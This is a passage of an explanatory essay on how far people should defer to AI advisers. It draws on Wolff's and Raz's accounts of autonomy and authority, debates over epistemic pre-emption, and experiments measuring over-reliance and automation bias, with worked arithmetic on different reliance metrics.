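# Relying on AI advisers for one type of question: limited deference and over-reliance

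## What does it mean to hand over judgement on one type of question?

Limited deference means letting an adviser settle one type of question while keeping one's own judgement on the rest. Most people treat their doctors, accountants and electricians this way. Robert Paul Wolff's *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) gives the example of a patient. When Wolff places himself in his doctor's hands, he writes, he commits himself to whatever treatment the doctor prescribes, "but only in regard to my health". By autonomy, Wolff meant deciding for oneself what one ought to do and taking responsibility for the decision. He thought the patient gives up some autonomy, but that doing so is plainly reasonable in at least some situations.

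It is less obvious how the arrangement would work with an AI chatbot. The same program will answer questions about a rash and a lease in the same fluent prose. Researchers who study how people use such systems worry about over-reliance, roughly, following a machine's advice more than is warranted. It helps to be clear about what Wolff's patient handed over to his doctor before asking whether he could hand it over to a chatbot.

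### Four ways of taking advice

Handing over judgement on one type of question means deferring to an adviser within a domain. A domain is a type of question, such as diagnosis or tax law, on which one can judge an adviser's reliability separately. Deference is taking an adviser's verdict as one's own because the adviser gave it, so acting on the verdict for some other reason is not deference. Wolff makes the same point about commands with the example of a sinking ship. A passenger follows the captain's orders about the lifeboats because everyone else is following them and confusion could drown people. He would do the same if another passenger had shouted the orders and the crowd had listened, so he complies without treating the captain as an authority.

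People take advice in at least four ways, and everyday talk about "trusting the experts" runs them together.

- Taking advice one has assessed. A mechanic tells a driver that the brake pads need replacing and holds the worn pad next to a new one. The driver looks and agrees. His belief now rests on what he saw. Wolff compares this to a mathematician who learns a proof from a colleague and checks for herself that it is valid.
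- Deferring on a single question. A woman asks a pharmacist whether she can take a cold remedy alongside her blood-pressure tablets. The pharmacist says no, and she puts the box back. She cannot check the pharmacology and does not try, but she has promised nothing about the next question.
- Delegating a whole domain. A shop owner gives an accountant all her tax affairs and signs the return every year without reading past the first page. This is delegation of judgement, a standing policy of deferring to an adviser on all questions in a domain. Wolff's patient has done the same with his health.
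- Deferring on everything. A grown man takes his father's word on which job to accept, whom to marry and where to keep his savings. Wolff allows that someone like this may hold back a few specified acts, such as killing, and that the submission may last for a fixed period or a lifetime.

Delegating is more demanding than deferring once. The woman at the pharmacy needs some reason to think the pharmacist is right about cold remedies, but the shop owner needs a reason to think her accountant is reliable across all of tax, including on questions neither of them has thought of yet. She also has to notice when a question falls outside tax, such as how to respond to a lawsuit from her landlord, because her policy of deferring to the accountant doesn't cover it.

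All four people were told something and acted on it. An onlooker who saw only the action could not tell the driver who checked from the shop owner who signed, which makes deference to machines hard to measure.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Experimenters mostly study reliance, which is behaviour, rather than the inner state. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish reliance from trust, which is an attitude. Someone short of time, for example, may rely on a system she does not much trust. Over-reliance is relying on an adviser more than its reliability on the question warrants, and under-reliance is relying on it less than that. Experiments usually measure over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

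One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or to miss what the machine did not flag. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review on AI and clinical reasoning, human-factors researchers first described it in aviation, and others later documented it in medicine. The EU's AI Act now uses the term too. In the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, high-risk systems must reach their users in a form that lets human overseers "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output.

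Automation bias produces commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alarm. To test for both, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list included one medicine that the patient should not have had. For three patients, the software raised an alert about that medicine and no other. For another three, it checked nothing, and the students knew this. For the remaining three, it gave no alert about the dangerous medicine but raised one about a safe medicine.

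The students left out the safe medicine in 229 of the 356 cases with a false alert (64.3%). With no alerts, they left out a comparable safe medicine only 7.4% of the time, so the software caused nearly all of these errors. They made omission errors, missing the dangerous medicine, in 277 of 356 cases (77.8%) when the software failed to flag it. But they also missed it 49.1% of the time when they had no software, so the faulty tool added about 29 percentage points. A correct alert reduced the misses to 8.3%, which is why hospitals want such tools.

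This experiment is old, and it tested students using simple software. The software was wrong for half of the patients it checked, far more often than the students had reason to expect. The experiment still shows both errors clearly. Fluent chatbots might make the bias worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

### How experiments count over-reliance

The 64.3% above comes from the plainest measure there is:

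over-reliance = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice given

Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people accept, and under-reliance is the share of correct advice that they reject. Omission errors don't fit the over-reliance measure because the machine gave no advice to accept, so experimenters have to compare them with the errors of a group that had no machine.

The formula has the same weakness as the onlooker. A person who would have given the same wrong answer alone ends up agreeing with wrong advice, even though the advice did not change her answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer already matches the AI's. Experimenters therefore tend to ask for an answer, show the advice, then ask again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found this two-step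 design in 20 of them. Ten experiments counted a shared mistake as over-reliance, which the review calls the traditional view, while another ten left shared mistakes out.

Researchers also use different denominators. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts only cases where the person first disagreed with the AI, and calculates the acceptance rate separately for correct and incorrect advice. The formula printed in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides by every initial disagreement, including those where the AI was right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports that the AI misled people in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially right.

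In an invented example, a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 74 right on her own, while the AI gets 80 right. On the 20 questions where the AI is wrong, she starts out right on 12 and wrong on 8, and the AI's advice leads her to change 3 of her 12 right answers. On the 80 where the AI is right, she starts out wrong on 18. She and the AI therefore disagree at first on 30 questions, the 12 that only she got right and the 18 that only the AI got right.

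| What the count divides by | Calculation | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong advice given | (8 + 3) ÷ 20 | 55% |
| Wrong advice she first disagreed with, as in *Beyond AI advice* | 3 ÷ 12 | 25% |
| All first disagreements, as in the formula of Raees and Papangelis | 3 ÷ 30 | 10% |
| All questions she first got right, as in *AI, Take the Wheel* | 3 ÷ 74 | 4% |

Her behaviour is the same in every row. The 1.7% from the question-answering teams and the 64.3% from the medical students are different quantities, so the gap between them is not evidence that people have become wiser.

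Whatever its denominator, the usual measure counts accepting wrong advice as over-reliance, even when following the adviser was reasonable. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happens to turn out badly. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI in the one case in 100,000 where it is wrong, the measure records over-reliance. Fok and Weld would rather judge the strategy than the outcome. On their view, reliance is appropriate when the person had good reason to expect the AI to do better than she would.

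Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn a similar idea into mathematics. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she ends up with the AI's answer, given that it differs from her own:

γ = Pr[final choice = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's answer]

They then work out γ for an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. A person over-relies if her γ is higher than that and under-relies if it is lower. Unlike the usual measure, this distinguishes someone who follows the AI too often from someone who follows it about as often as she should but on the wrong occasions, because she cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones. The distinction explains a puzzling pattern in the literature. People with AI help often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they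 should have followed it more. Yet when researchers count the mistakes, most of the loss comes from following it when it was wrong.

If the person in the table can't tell which of the AI's answers are bad, her best policy is to accept all of them, which gives her 80 right answers instead of 74. It also raises her score on the plain formula from 55% to 100%, because she now accepts every piece of wrong advice she gets. Anyone who delegates a domain and sticks to it will score 100%, as Wolff's patient does with his doctor. So a high rate does not by itself show that a person was wrong to delegate. We also need to know how well she would have done alone and whether she had some means of catching the errors. The medical students did, because they could open a standard drug reference from the alert itself, and the experimenters had told them to check it. Their 64.3% is over-reliance by any of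 these definitions.

### One adviser for every question

The prescribing software's designers had limited it to commenting on prescriptions, so a student who trusted it too much could go wrong only about medicines. Nearly all the methods for measuring reliance developed around tools like this, which give one recommendation on one kind of task.

A general-purpose assistant answers questions in every domain through the same interface. If Wolff's patient wants legal advice, he has to find a lawyer and make an appointment, which makes him decide again whom to trust. A chatbot user just types the next question. She may have sensible grounds for relying on the assistant about her medication, and a minute later she is asking it whether the hospital owes her compensation, without ever having decided to delegate her legal affairs. She could drift this way from delegating one domain to deferring on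 everything, though whether people's trust actually spreads like this is an empirical question.

Ibrahim and colleagues think the design of language models invites over-reliance. They warn that the breadth of these systems can foster an "illusion of universal competence" that hides how uneven they are across domains. Theirs is a position paper, and they admit that direct evidence of over-reliance on language models is still thin. They attribute this partly to the lack of valid ways to measure it, and their case on this point is strong. A long conversation may have no single moment at which the user accepts or rejects anything. She may find the assistant's argument convincing but ignore its recommendation. Outside fields like programming, there is often no agreed right answer. If over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, somebody has to judge which advice was wrong, and nobody can do that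 when the question is whether to leave a marriage.

They propose to define over-reliance by outcomes instead, so that a person over-relied if she relied on the system and did not achieve what she wanted. That definition would at least apply to career advice and relationships. But it is open to Fok and Weld's complaint about the best doctor in the world, since relying on good advice would count as over-reliance if bad luck spoiled the result.

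AI advisers raise two questions about handing over judgement. The first is whether a person may delegate her judgement in one domain to a system that will answer questions in all of them. The second is whether, if she may, she can keep the delegation to that domain when the interface gives her no sign that she has left it. To do as well as Wolff's patient, she would have to rely on the assistant about her health as far as its record on health warrants, and treat its first answer about the law as if it came from an adviser she had never met.

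## Does limited deference cost a person their autonomy?

Wolff thinks it is reasonable for a patient to give up some autonomy to his doctor, but he also calls autonomy a person's primary obligation. These claims are hard to reconcile. If the patient is neglecting a duty, so is everyone who lets an adviser, whether a doctor or a chatbot, settle a question for them.

### Wolff's argument

Wolff argued that no state has a right to its citizens' obedience, and he based this argument on a general account of responsibility.

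1. Adults can choose how to act and can reason about their choices, so they have a duty to take responsibility for what they do.
2. Taking responsibility means trying to work out what one ought to do, which involves gathering knowledge, examining one's motives and predicting outcomes, and then making the final decision oneself.
3. Someone who does this is autonomous. She may do what another person tells her, but not because that person told her.
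4. Obeying means doing something because somebody said so. Someone who accepts commands without judging whether they are good or wise therefore forfeits her autonomy.
5. The duty to be autonomous never lapses. So nobody can owe a state obedience simply because it is the state.

The duty doesn't require people to deliberate all day, and Wolff allows that a responsible person may get things wrong, provided she tried to find out what was right. She listens to advice, but Wolff requires her to determine for herself whether it is good. She may not learn her moral obligations by accepting what others tell her, as people accept an explorer's reports of places they cannot see.

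Wolff thinks a man who forfeits his autonomy, by choosing mindless obedience or even slavery, is still morally responsible for everything he does. He may well stop feeling responsible, though. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, quotes the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who ran experiments in which volunteers obeyed orders to give what they took to be electric shocks. Milgram thought losing the sense of responsibility was the most far-reaching effect of submitting to authority.

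Medical ethicists usually mean something different by autonomy than Wolff does. *A Genealogy of Autonomy* (Genuis, 2021) traces their principle of respect for autonomy to John Stuart Mill's idea of political liberty, and contrasts it with Immanuel Kant's idea of autonomy as a moral obligation, on which Wolff drew. If a patient signs the consent form and tells her surgeon to do whatever he thinks best, he has respected her right to decide and may have met the standard of medical ethics, but by Wolff's standard she has still forfeited her autonomy. Pointing out that a chatbot only makes suggestions therefore doesn't answer Wolff, because the user can still choose to do whatever it suggests without deciding for herself.

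### The trouble with the doctor

In his concession about the doctor, Wolff goes so far as to wonder whether it is ever reasonable, in a world of technical expertise, *not* to give up one's autonomy. Yet his case against the state assumes that everyone has a continuing obligation to achieve "the highest degree of autonomy possible", and a patient who could read up on his illness but doesn't bother fails to meet that obligation.

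Perhaps the duty of autonomy is only one duty among several. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Wolff, "The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy"*, the notes for a 2012 MIT course on the philosophy of law, asks why anyone should think that it overrides the others. If it doesn't, the patient can weigh it against his health and decide that his health matters more. But a citizen could then weigh it against public safety, so Wolff would have to argue law by law that obedience isn't justified, and he would no longer have shown that legitimate authority is impossible in principle. If the duty does override all the others, Wolff's argument for anarchism stands, but the patient is doing wrong.

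Wolff could point out that a patient is free to leave the doctor's office, while a state demands obedience. That is a good reason to be warier of states than of doctors, but it doesn't show that a patient who stays keeps his autonomy, because he still does what the doctor says without judging it.

Wolff writes that forfeiture of autonomy comes in "many forms and degrees", which suggests that limited deference costs a person only a little of it. Someone who follows her doctor's orders during an illness, for example, keeps her own judgement on everything else.

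This seems right, but it still leaves a small loss of autonomy. The number of questions a person defers on is also a poor measure of that loss. A man with cancer might lose almost no autonomy by deferring to his oncologist on a hundred questions about doses, but he could lose far more by deferring on whether to stop chemotherapy and go home. Small losses also add up. A woman who does what her doctor says about health, her lawyer about disputes and her accountant about money has given none of them control of her life, yet she may not be deciding much herself. Her advisers will sometimes disagree, though, and when the lawyer tells her to contest a bill and the accountant tells her to pay it, she has to decide what she cares about. If she puts every question to one assistant, she may never have to make that decision.

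One could also argue that the patient loses no autonomy. He chose the doctor, knew that she had trained for years and he had not, and concluded that he would probably recover faster by doing as she said. So he did work out what he ought to do, which was to follow her instructions.

Wolff's example of a passenger on a sinking ship comes close to limited deference. The passenger treats the captain's order as one more fact about his situation and makes his own decision. A patient can likewise treat a prescription as evidence about what will cure him. But the passenger would have followed anyone the crowd was following, while the patient would ignore a prescription written by another patient. He cares who wrote it because doctors are more often right about medicines, and he need not think that the doctor has a right to his obedience.

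The MIT notes make a similar point. Wolff writes as if good advice merely makes people aware of reasons they can then see for themselves, but advisers cannot always show the reasons that guide them. Sometimes a reliable person's recommendation is itself a reason to act. Wolff rules out taking someone's word, as we do with explorers, only on moral obligations, so a patient may still take a doctor's word about antibiotics. But a prescription is rarely just a report of fact. A doctor who prescribes a cough medicine that causes drowsiness has decided that relieving a dry cough matters more to this patient than a clear head, and he might have disagreed if she had asked.

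Choosing an adviser well at the start is also not enough to preserve a person's autonomy. A man might choose a guru after years of careful study and then obey him for life. If that one judgment were enough, Wolff's voluntary slave would be autonomous too. The patient differs from the disciple because he keeps judging. He notices when the doctor starts giving him investment tips, and he would look for another doctor if he learned that she had lost her licence. He remains autonomous because he keeps the choice of adviser open and keeps checking whether his reasons for it still hold.

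An AI system makes this supervision harder in one respect, because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight while keeping the name and interface. A user who chose the assistant on good evidence in spring may be relying by autumn on a different model that her evidence doesn't cover.

*Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority* defends deference more radically, arguing that it cannot undermine responsibility at all. It draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's account of intentional action, on which a person's reason for acting is whatever she would answer if asked why she did it. The essay argues that this reason can come only from her own will, even when other people influenced it. Suppose a friend asks a patient why he is taking his tablets and he says, "Because my doctor told me to." He has made the doctor's word his reason, so the act is his own and he is responsible for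 it.

This is a convincing point about who must answer for the act, and Wolff already agreed with it. But he complained that people who obey neglect the work of finding out what they ought to do. The disciple has stopped thinking even though his obedience is also fully his own.

### Raz's service conception

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, gave the best-known reply to Wolff in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and later modified and defended it in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). Raz called his view the service conception because he held that authorities exist to serve the people under them, by helping them act on reasons they already have. He argues that authority is compatible with autonomy and, as Gur points out, does not deny that autonomy matters as much as Wolff thought.

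The service conception consists of three theses. Raz illustrated them with an arbitrator, whom two people ask to settle a dispute.

- The dependence thesis concerns what an authority should base its directives on, namely reasons that already apply to the people it directs. An arbitrator in a quarrel over wages should look at the work and the contract, and not at what would please his friends.
- The normal justification thesis concerns when someone has authority. The normal way to show it is to show that a person would comply better with the reasons that apply to her by accepting the other's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly.
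- The pre-emption thesis concerns what a directive does once the authority has given it. It replaces some of the person's own reasons instead of joining them on the scales. The two parties asked for a ruling because they could not agree about the reasons, so it would be pointless for each to weigh them again before deciding whether to accept it.

Raz defends pre-emption with an argument about error, which *Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority* illustrates with Raz's example of a financial expert who judges better than his client when to sell certain shares. The client could often improve his results by forming his own opinion and then giving the expert's some extra weight. But whenever he still followed his own opinion, he would make mistakes at his old rate. He can do as well as the expert only by letting the expert's judgement replace his own. The argument assumes that the client cannot tell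 which disagreements he is right about. It concerns what to do, and whether beliefs should be replaced in the same way is a separate question.

Pre-emption, as Raz meant it, leaves people free to think for themselves. A client may study the market as much as he likes, so long as he doesn't act on his own conclusions in place of the expert's. Raz also distinguished great mistakes from clear ones. If someone adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, the answer is clearly wrong even if it is out by less than one. By contrast, someone might miss an error of several thousand unless they redid the sum. Raz took no position on whether a clear mistake releases people from a directive. He argued only that such an exception would be compatible with pre-emption, because spotting a clear mistake doesn't require going through the reasons again. For example,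 a patient could follow every other prescription and still refuse one made out in somebody else's name.

Under the normal justification thesis, authority varies with the person and the subject. In Raz's example, an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, although most of her neighbours are. Gur notes that Raz rejected any general obligation to obey the law. The authority of advisers varies in the same way. For example, suppose an AI assistant and three people each answer 100 questions about medicines and 100 about tenancy law, all equally important.

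| | Right on medicines | Right on tenancy law | Would do better by following the assistant on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 90 | 70 | |
| Shop worker | 50 | 50 | Both |
| Pharmacist | 96 | 50 | Tenancy law |
| Housing lawyer | 50 | 95 | Medicines |

It would not make sense for anyone in the table to ask whether the assistant is trustworthy in general. The pharmacist, for example, should follow it about her lease and ignore it at work. Wolff's patient does something similar, and Raz supplies the reason. The patient defers to his doctor only about his health because the doctor has no advantage on other subjects.

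The thesis may be too easy to satisfy because it only compares following the adviser with deciding alone. The shop worker passes the test on tenancy law even though the assistant gets 30 questions wrong, and even if he would do better to visit a free legal clinic down the road. Raz added in 2006 that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Without grounds for reliable beliefs about whom to follow, they could benefit from an authority only by luck. The people in the table have scores to go by, but a user who has never seen an assistant's record on tenancy law lacks that evidence, however good the assistant may be.

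Raz also limited authority to matters on which getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. This limit appears in the 1986 book, and in 2006 he made it an explicit condition, often called the independence condition. Few people feel that it matters whether they choose the dose of an antibiotic themselves. But a woman might have good reason to choose her own husband, even if a matchmaking program would on average choose better, because it matters that the marriage is her own doing.

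This condition can permit deference on some questions in a domain but not on others. The antibiotic dose and whether to stop chemotherapy are both questions about health, and an oncologist may know far more than the patient about each. Wolff's phrase "only in regard to my health" covers both. Raz would let the patient defer on the dose but keep the decision about chemotherapy, at least if deciding it himself matters more to him than getting the best medical outcome. Raz gives no formula for sorting questions this way, and people will sort them differently, since some patients would be relieved not to decide about chemotherapy.

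Raz thought this answered Wolff. In the passage about the expert, he says that accepting authority in these conditions is the right way to discharge moral responsibility, not an abdication of it. Gur is less sure, and argues that even if the service conception is correct, the tension between authority and autonomy remains, because one aspect of a person's autonomy gives way to another. The independence condition supports Gur. If people lost nothing by letting someone else decide, the condition would not need to exempt the matters on which deciding for oneself is more important. The patient who takes the prescribed dose does lose something by Wolff's standard, but it is worth so little to him that he would be foolish to keep it at the expense of his health.

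### Does an adviser need a right to command?

Stephen Darwall, an American moral philosopher, thinks Raz explains when we have reason to follow someone, but not when that person has a right to our obedience. Suppose a woman would save far better for retirement if she did whatever her neighbour, a retired fund manager, told her. She has an excellent reason to follow him. But if he orders her to sell her bonds, she does him no wrong by refusing, because he has no right to her obedience, however much richer it would make her.

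Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that the normal justification thesis gives "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. A bribe to believe that the earth is flat is such a reason, because it makes the belief profitable but no more likely to be true. Likewise, the benefits of treating the neighbour as an authority do not make him one. Darwall thinks a real authority is someone to whom one is answerable. A review of his book *The Second Person Standpoint* illustrates this with a promise to deliver ten pounds of butter in exchange for ten guns. Once the guns arrive, the promiser has a good reason to deliver the butter, and the other party can also demand it and hold him to account if he fails. Darwall agrees with Raz that an authority's directives pre-empt other reasons, but he denies that doing better by following someone is enough to make that person an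 authority.

Raz replied to a version of this objection in 2010. In *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, McBride (2011) finds that the reply depends on two epistemic principles and leaves open whether it succeeds. Darwall seems to have a strong point against governments and employers, because they claim that people owe them obedience, and being right more often does not obviously mean that people owe it.

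Most advisers don't claim a right to command. Darwall distinguishes the authority to command from expertise, including a trusted adviser's expertise on practical matters. A patient who doesn't take the tablets his doctor "ordered" harms himself but disobeys no one. The same is true of a chatbot's user who ignores its advice, even if the advice is phrased as a command. She needs a good enough reason to follow the advice, and the normal justification thesis can provide one without giving the chatbot a right to be obeyed. Darwall's objection therefore doesn't apply to her deference.

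His point also matters when an institution tells people to follow software. Suppose a hospital manager instructs nurses to see patients in the order that software recommends. The nurses may then have a duty to follow the ranking, but they owe it to their employer under their contracts. The software's accuracy may be why the manager gave the instruction, but it does not create the duty. An employee who thinks the ranking is dangerous should raise this with the manager.

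Advice that isn't a command also spares people part of what they dislike about authority. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority*, doubts that pointing to an authority's greater wisdom fully soothes "the sting of command". A police officer who requires someone to hand over a weapon does much more than advise it, and people may resent the demand as an affront to their liberty. Owens notes that Raz later acknowledged the difference between subjecting one's will to another's and merely not deciding for oneself. Darwall's worry doesn't apply to someone who follows a chatbot's advice about her blood pressure, because she has not submitted to anyone's will, but Wolff's still does, because she has not decided for herself.

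Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right to Tell Me What to Do*, argues that the normal justification thesis fails even as an account of when an individual is justified in accepting someone as a pre-emptive authority. This claim would apply to a woman who wants only to avoid a dangerous combination of drugs and knows that a program detects such combinations better than she does, but it is hard to believe in her case. It is easier to believe about choices she has to live with for years, but the independence condition already gives her reason to hesitate before deferring on those.

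Darwall's emphasis on accountability points to a possible difference between Wolff's patient and the chatbot user. The patient isn't accountable to his doctor, but he can demand that she explain herself, and he can complain or sue if she was careless. A chatbot can't owe its user an explanation, although the company that sells it might. A person who hands her judgement over to a chatbot is still responsible for what she does with its advice, and she may have nobody to share that responsibility with.

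## Should an adviser's verdict replace a person's own reasons or be weighed with them?

Raz's pre-emption thesis was about action, so a patient who followed it would take the tablets her doctor prescribed but could still doubt that she had the illness they treat. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks the doctor's verdict should also settle what the patient believes. Zagzebski's critics think the patient should give the verdict a lot of weight but still weigh it against whatever else she knows. A chatbot user faces the same choice whenever the chatbot's answer conflicts with her own.

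### The track-record argument

An epistemic authority is an adviser much better placed than oneself to reach the truth in a given domain. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) defends the pre-emption view, on which an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces their other reasons on the question. On the rival total-evidence view, the person weighs the authority's verdict together with their own reasons.

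Zagzebski adapts Raz's test for who has authority. A person may treat someone as an authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the other person believes than by working it out herself. Baril explains in a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* that the person's reason for believing the authority then doesn't depend on what the authority believes. A patient who believes her rash is psoriasis because her doctor says so would have had the same reason to believe it was eczema if the doctor had said that instead.

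Zagzebski's main argument comes from Raz's case of the financial expert, and a little arithmetic makes it clearer. Suppose an adviser answers yes-or-no questions about medicines correctly 90% of the time and a user gets 70% right. Their errors are independent, so the adviser is no more likely to slip on the questions she gets wrong than on the others. Out of 100 questions:

- both are right on 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63
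- only the adviser is right on 0.9 × 0.3 × 100 = 27
- only the user is right on 0.1 × 0.7 × 100 = 7
- both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.3 × 100 = 3

They disagree on 34 questions, and the adviser is right on 27 of those, or 79%.

| What the user does when they disagree | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Keeps her own answer | 63 + 7 = 70 |
| Follows the adviser half the time, at random | 63 + 17 = 80 |
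| Always follows the adviser | 63 + 27 = 90 |

A sensible person overrides the adviser when she feels surest, rather than at random. Suppose that on 20 of the 100 questions she is right 95% of the time, and she knows which 20 they are. If she relies on her own judgment for those, she gets 19 right where the adviser would get 18, and her total rises from 90 to 91. But if she is overconfident and is right on them only at her usual rate of 70%, she gets 14 right and her total falls to 86, a loss four times the size of the possible gain.

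She needs further evidence to override the adviser on a single question. When they disagree, the odds are 27 to 7 against her, so the new evidence has to favour her answer by about 4 to 1. Her original hunch doesn't count as new evidence, because the 70% already includes it. Agreement from a second adviser who is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would be just enough, raising her chance of being right to about 51%.

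Arnon Keren accepts pre-emption but rejects this argument for it. Raz's client could only sell his shares or keep them, while someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. Suspending judgement gives up the chance of a true belief to avoid the risk of a false one, and Keren thinks people should do this on at least some questions where they disagree with the expert. Zagzebski replies that the expert can suspend judgement too, so people still do best by believing when the expert believes and suspending judgement when the expert does. She allows that someone who cares more about avoiding false beliefs than about gaining true ones might reasonably suspend judgement more often.

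Keren's position does better in this case. Suppose the user gains one point for each true belief and loses five for each false one, as might suit somebody asking which medicines are safe to combine. If she believes the adviser every time, she scores 90 − 50 = 40. If she believes only the 66 answers on which they agree and suspends judgement on the rest, she scores 63 − 15 = 48. The adviser can't pick out those 66 answers for her, because it lacks information about which questions she would have answered differently.

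### Objections from absurd advice and from agreement

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) that pre-emption leaves people no way to reject an authority's claim when it is "obviously false or otherwise outrageous". A stock example is a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Lackey's own example is a trusted pastor who tells his congregation that women are morally inferior to men. If the pastor's word replaces all of a listener's reasons on the subject, she has no grounds left for objecting, and Lackey wonders how the claim could even strike her as crazy.

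Lackey (2021), in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, raises a related objection about experts who prey on the people who trust them. If a doctor tells a patient that an assault is part of her treatment, her own sense that something is wrong may be her best evidence, but pre-emption seems to require her to ignore it.

Christoph Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, calls Zagzebski's approach "Hobbesian" and thinks it goes especially wrong when a person already shares the authority's belief, perhaps for the same reasons. For example, a medical student might spot a fracture on an X-ray and be able to point to the break before her professor looks and agrees. On the pre-emption view, the student should now believe in the fracture only because the professor does, which is strange given that she understood the X-ray herself.

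Agreement should also make people more confident. The user and the adviser in the example agree on 66 questions and are right on 63 of them, or 95%. When they disagree, the adviser is right 79% of the time. If the user replaces her own reasons with the adviser's verdict, she will be 90% confident whether or not they agree, which is too low when they do and too high when they don't.

### Why an expert's word might cancel one's own evidence

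Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority: Preemption Through Undercutting Defeat*, defend a more limited version of pre-emption. They rely on undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to think that a piece of evidence doesn't support what it seemed to support. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, gives the example of Fred, who sees widgets that look red. A trustworthy colleague tells him that a red light is shining on them. Fred can no longer judge the widgets' colour by how they look, even though his colleague hasn't shown that they aren't red.

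Constantin and Grundmann think an expert's opinion affects a layperson's evidence in much the same way. Grundmann describes a pupil, Sara, who learns what Einstein discovered about simultaneity, which clashes with her everyday experience. But Einstein had everyday experience too, and she can assume he took it into account. If she adds her own experience to his verdict, she counts the same evidence twice and moves away from a judgement she regards as better than her own.

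This is a good reply to Jäger when the layperson's evidence is only part of what the expert has already weighed. The layperson's agreement is then no further evidence that the expert is right. If that were true of the user and the adviser, they would disagree on 25 questions instead of 34, and the adviser would be right 90% of the time whether or not the user agreed. The user would gain no accuracy by weighing her own reasons with the adviser's verdict. Whether she gains any therefore depends largely on whether their errors are independent.

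Sara plainly knows nothing about simultaneity that Einstein didn't. A patient asking a chatbot about a rash is in a different position. She knows what she ate last night and what the rash looked like on Tuesday, and the chatbot has only what she typed or uploaded. Grundmann's argument already makes room for this, because he limits it to cases that meet three conditions:

- The layperson has no reason to think she holds relevant evidence that the expert lacks.
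- She has no reason to think the expert relied on considerations from outside the domain.
- She has no reason to think the same evidence could rationally support different answers.

He thinks most meetings between laypeople and experts satisfy all three. That is plausible for a doctor who examines a patient and asks the right questions, but less so for a chatbot that answers a two-line message.

In Lackey's case of the outrageous doctor, Grundmann says that a person's replaced reasons remain in her mind, so the advice will still seem crazy to her, much as an optical illusion persists after someone has explained it. But she isn't entitled to use those reasons to reject the advice. Zagzebski would let her stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Grundmann objects that her medical reasons against the doctor are the ones his word has already cancelled, so she can't use them to reject his authority,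 just as Fred can't use a closer look at the widgets to prove his colleague wrong.

A patient who defers to her doctor can still use reasons that don't require medical training, such as what other doctors think. She can reject a prescription for 40,000 pills an hour because nobody could swallow that many. And if a doctor looks at her brain scan and tells her she isn't in pain, she can trust what she feels.

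Grundmann accepts that laypeople will sometimes have to believe things that sound absurd, and he gives a good example of why they should. If a rope tied tightly around the equator were made 12 metres longer, it would sit about 1.9 metres (12 ÷ 2π) above the surface all the way round. Most people guess that it would hardly lift off the ground. Anyone who dismissed a mathematician's answer because it felt wrong would be making a mistake.

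Grundmann concedes that an expert's word fully cancels a layperson's reasons only if she has strong evidence that he is an expert. If her evidence is weak, his word cancels her reasons only partly, and she may reject an outrageous claim simply because it is outrageous. Most people probably know much less about a chatbot's record on their question than about a doctor's training. So even on Grundmann's view, users will often be entitled to reject a chatbot's advice because it sounds absurd.

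### Can an AI system be an authority?

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this debate to AI systems. He first has to show that they can be epistemic authorities. Some philosophers require an authority to have beliefs and to be able to communicate the reasons for them, which seems to rule out machines. Others, including Rico Hauswald, require only that it be in a better position to supply reliable knowledge. Lange agrees with Hauswald. He finds the claim that AI systems already serve as authorities so compelling that he treats it as a reason to reject the belief requirement.

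That won't persuade anyone who thinks a diagnostic program is just an excellent instrument. But the dispute matters less for deference than it might seem, because the track-record argument depends only on reliability. Zagzebski is willing to call a satellite navigation system authoritative, but she thinks human authority is stronger because it includes trust between two people, a relationship a driver doesn't have with a navigation system.

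AI Preemptionism is Lange's term for the view that an AI authority's output should replace the user's own reasons. He sees its appeal, since some narrow systems are very accurate and never get tired. He also says they work without social or economic pressures, which is hard to accept of products that companies sell. But he rejects the view because he thinks opacity strengthens three objections to pre-emption.

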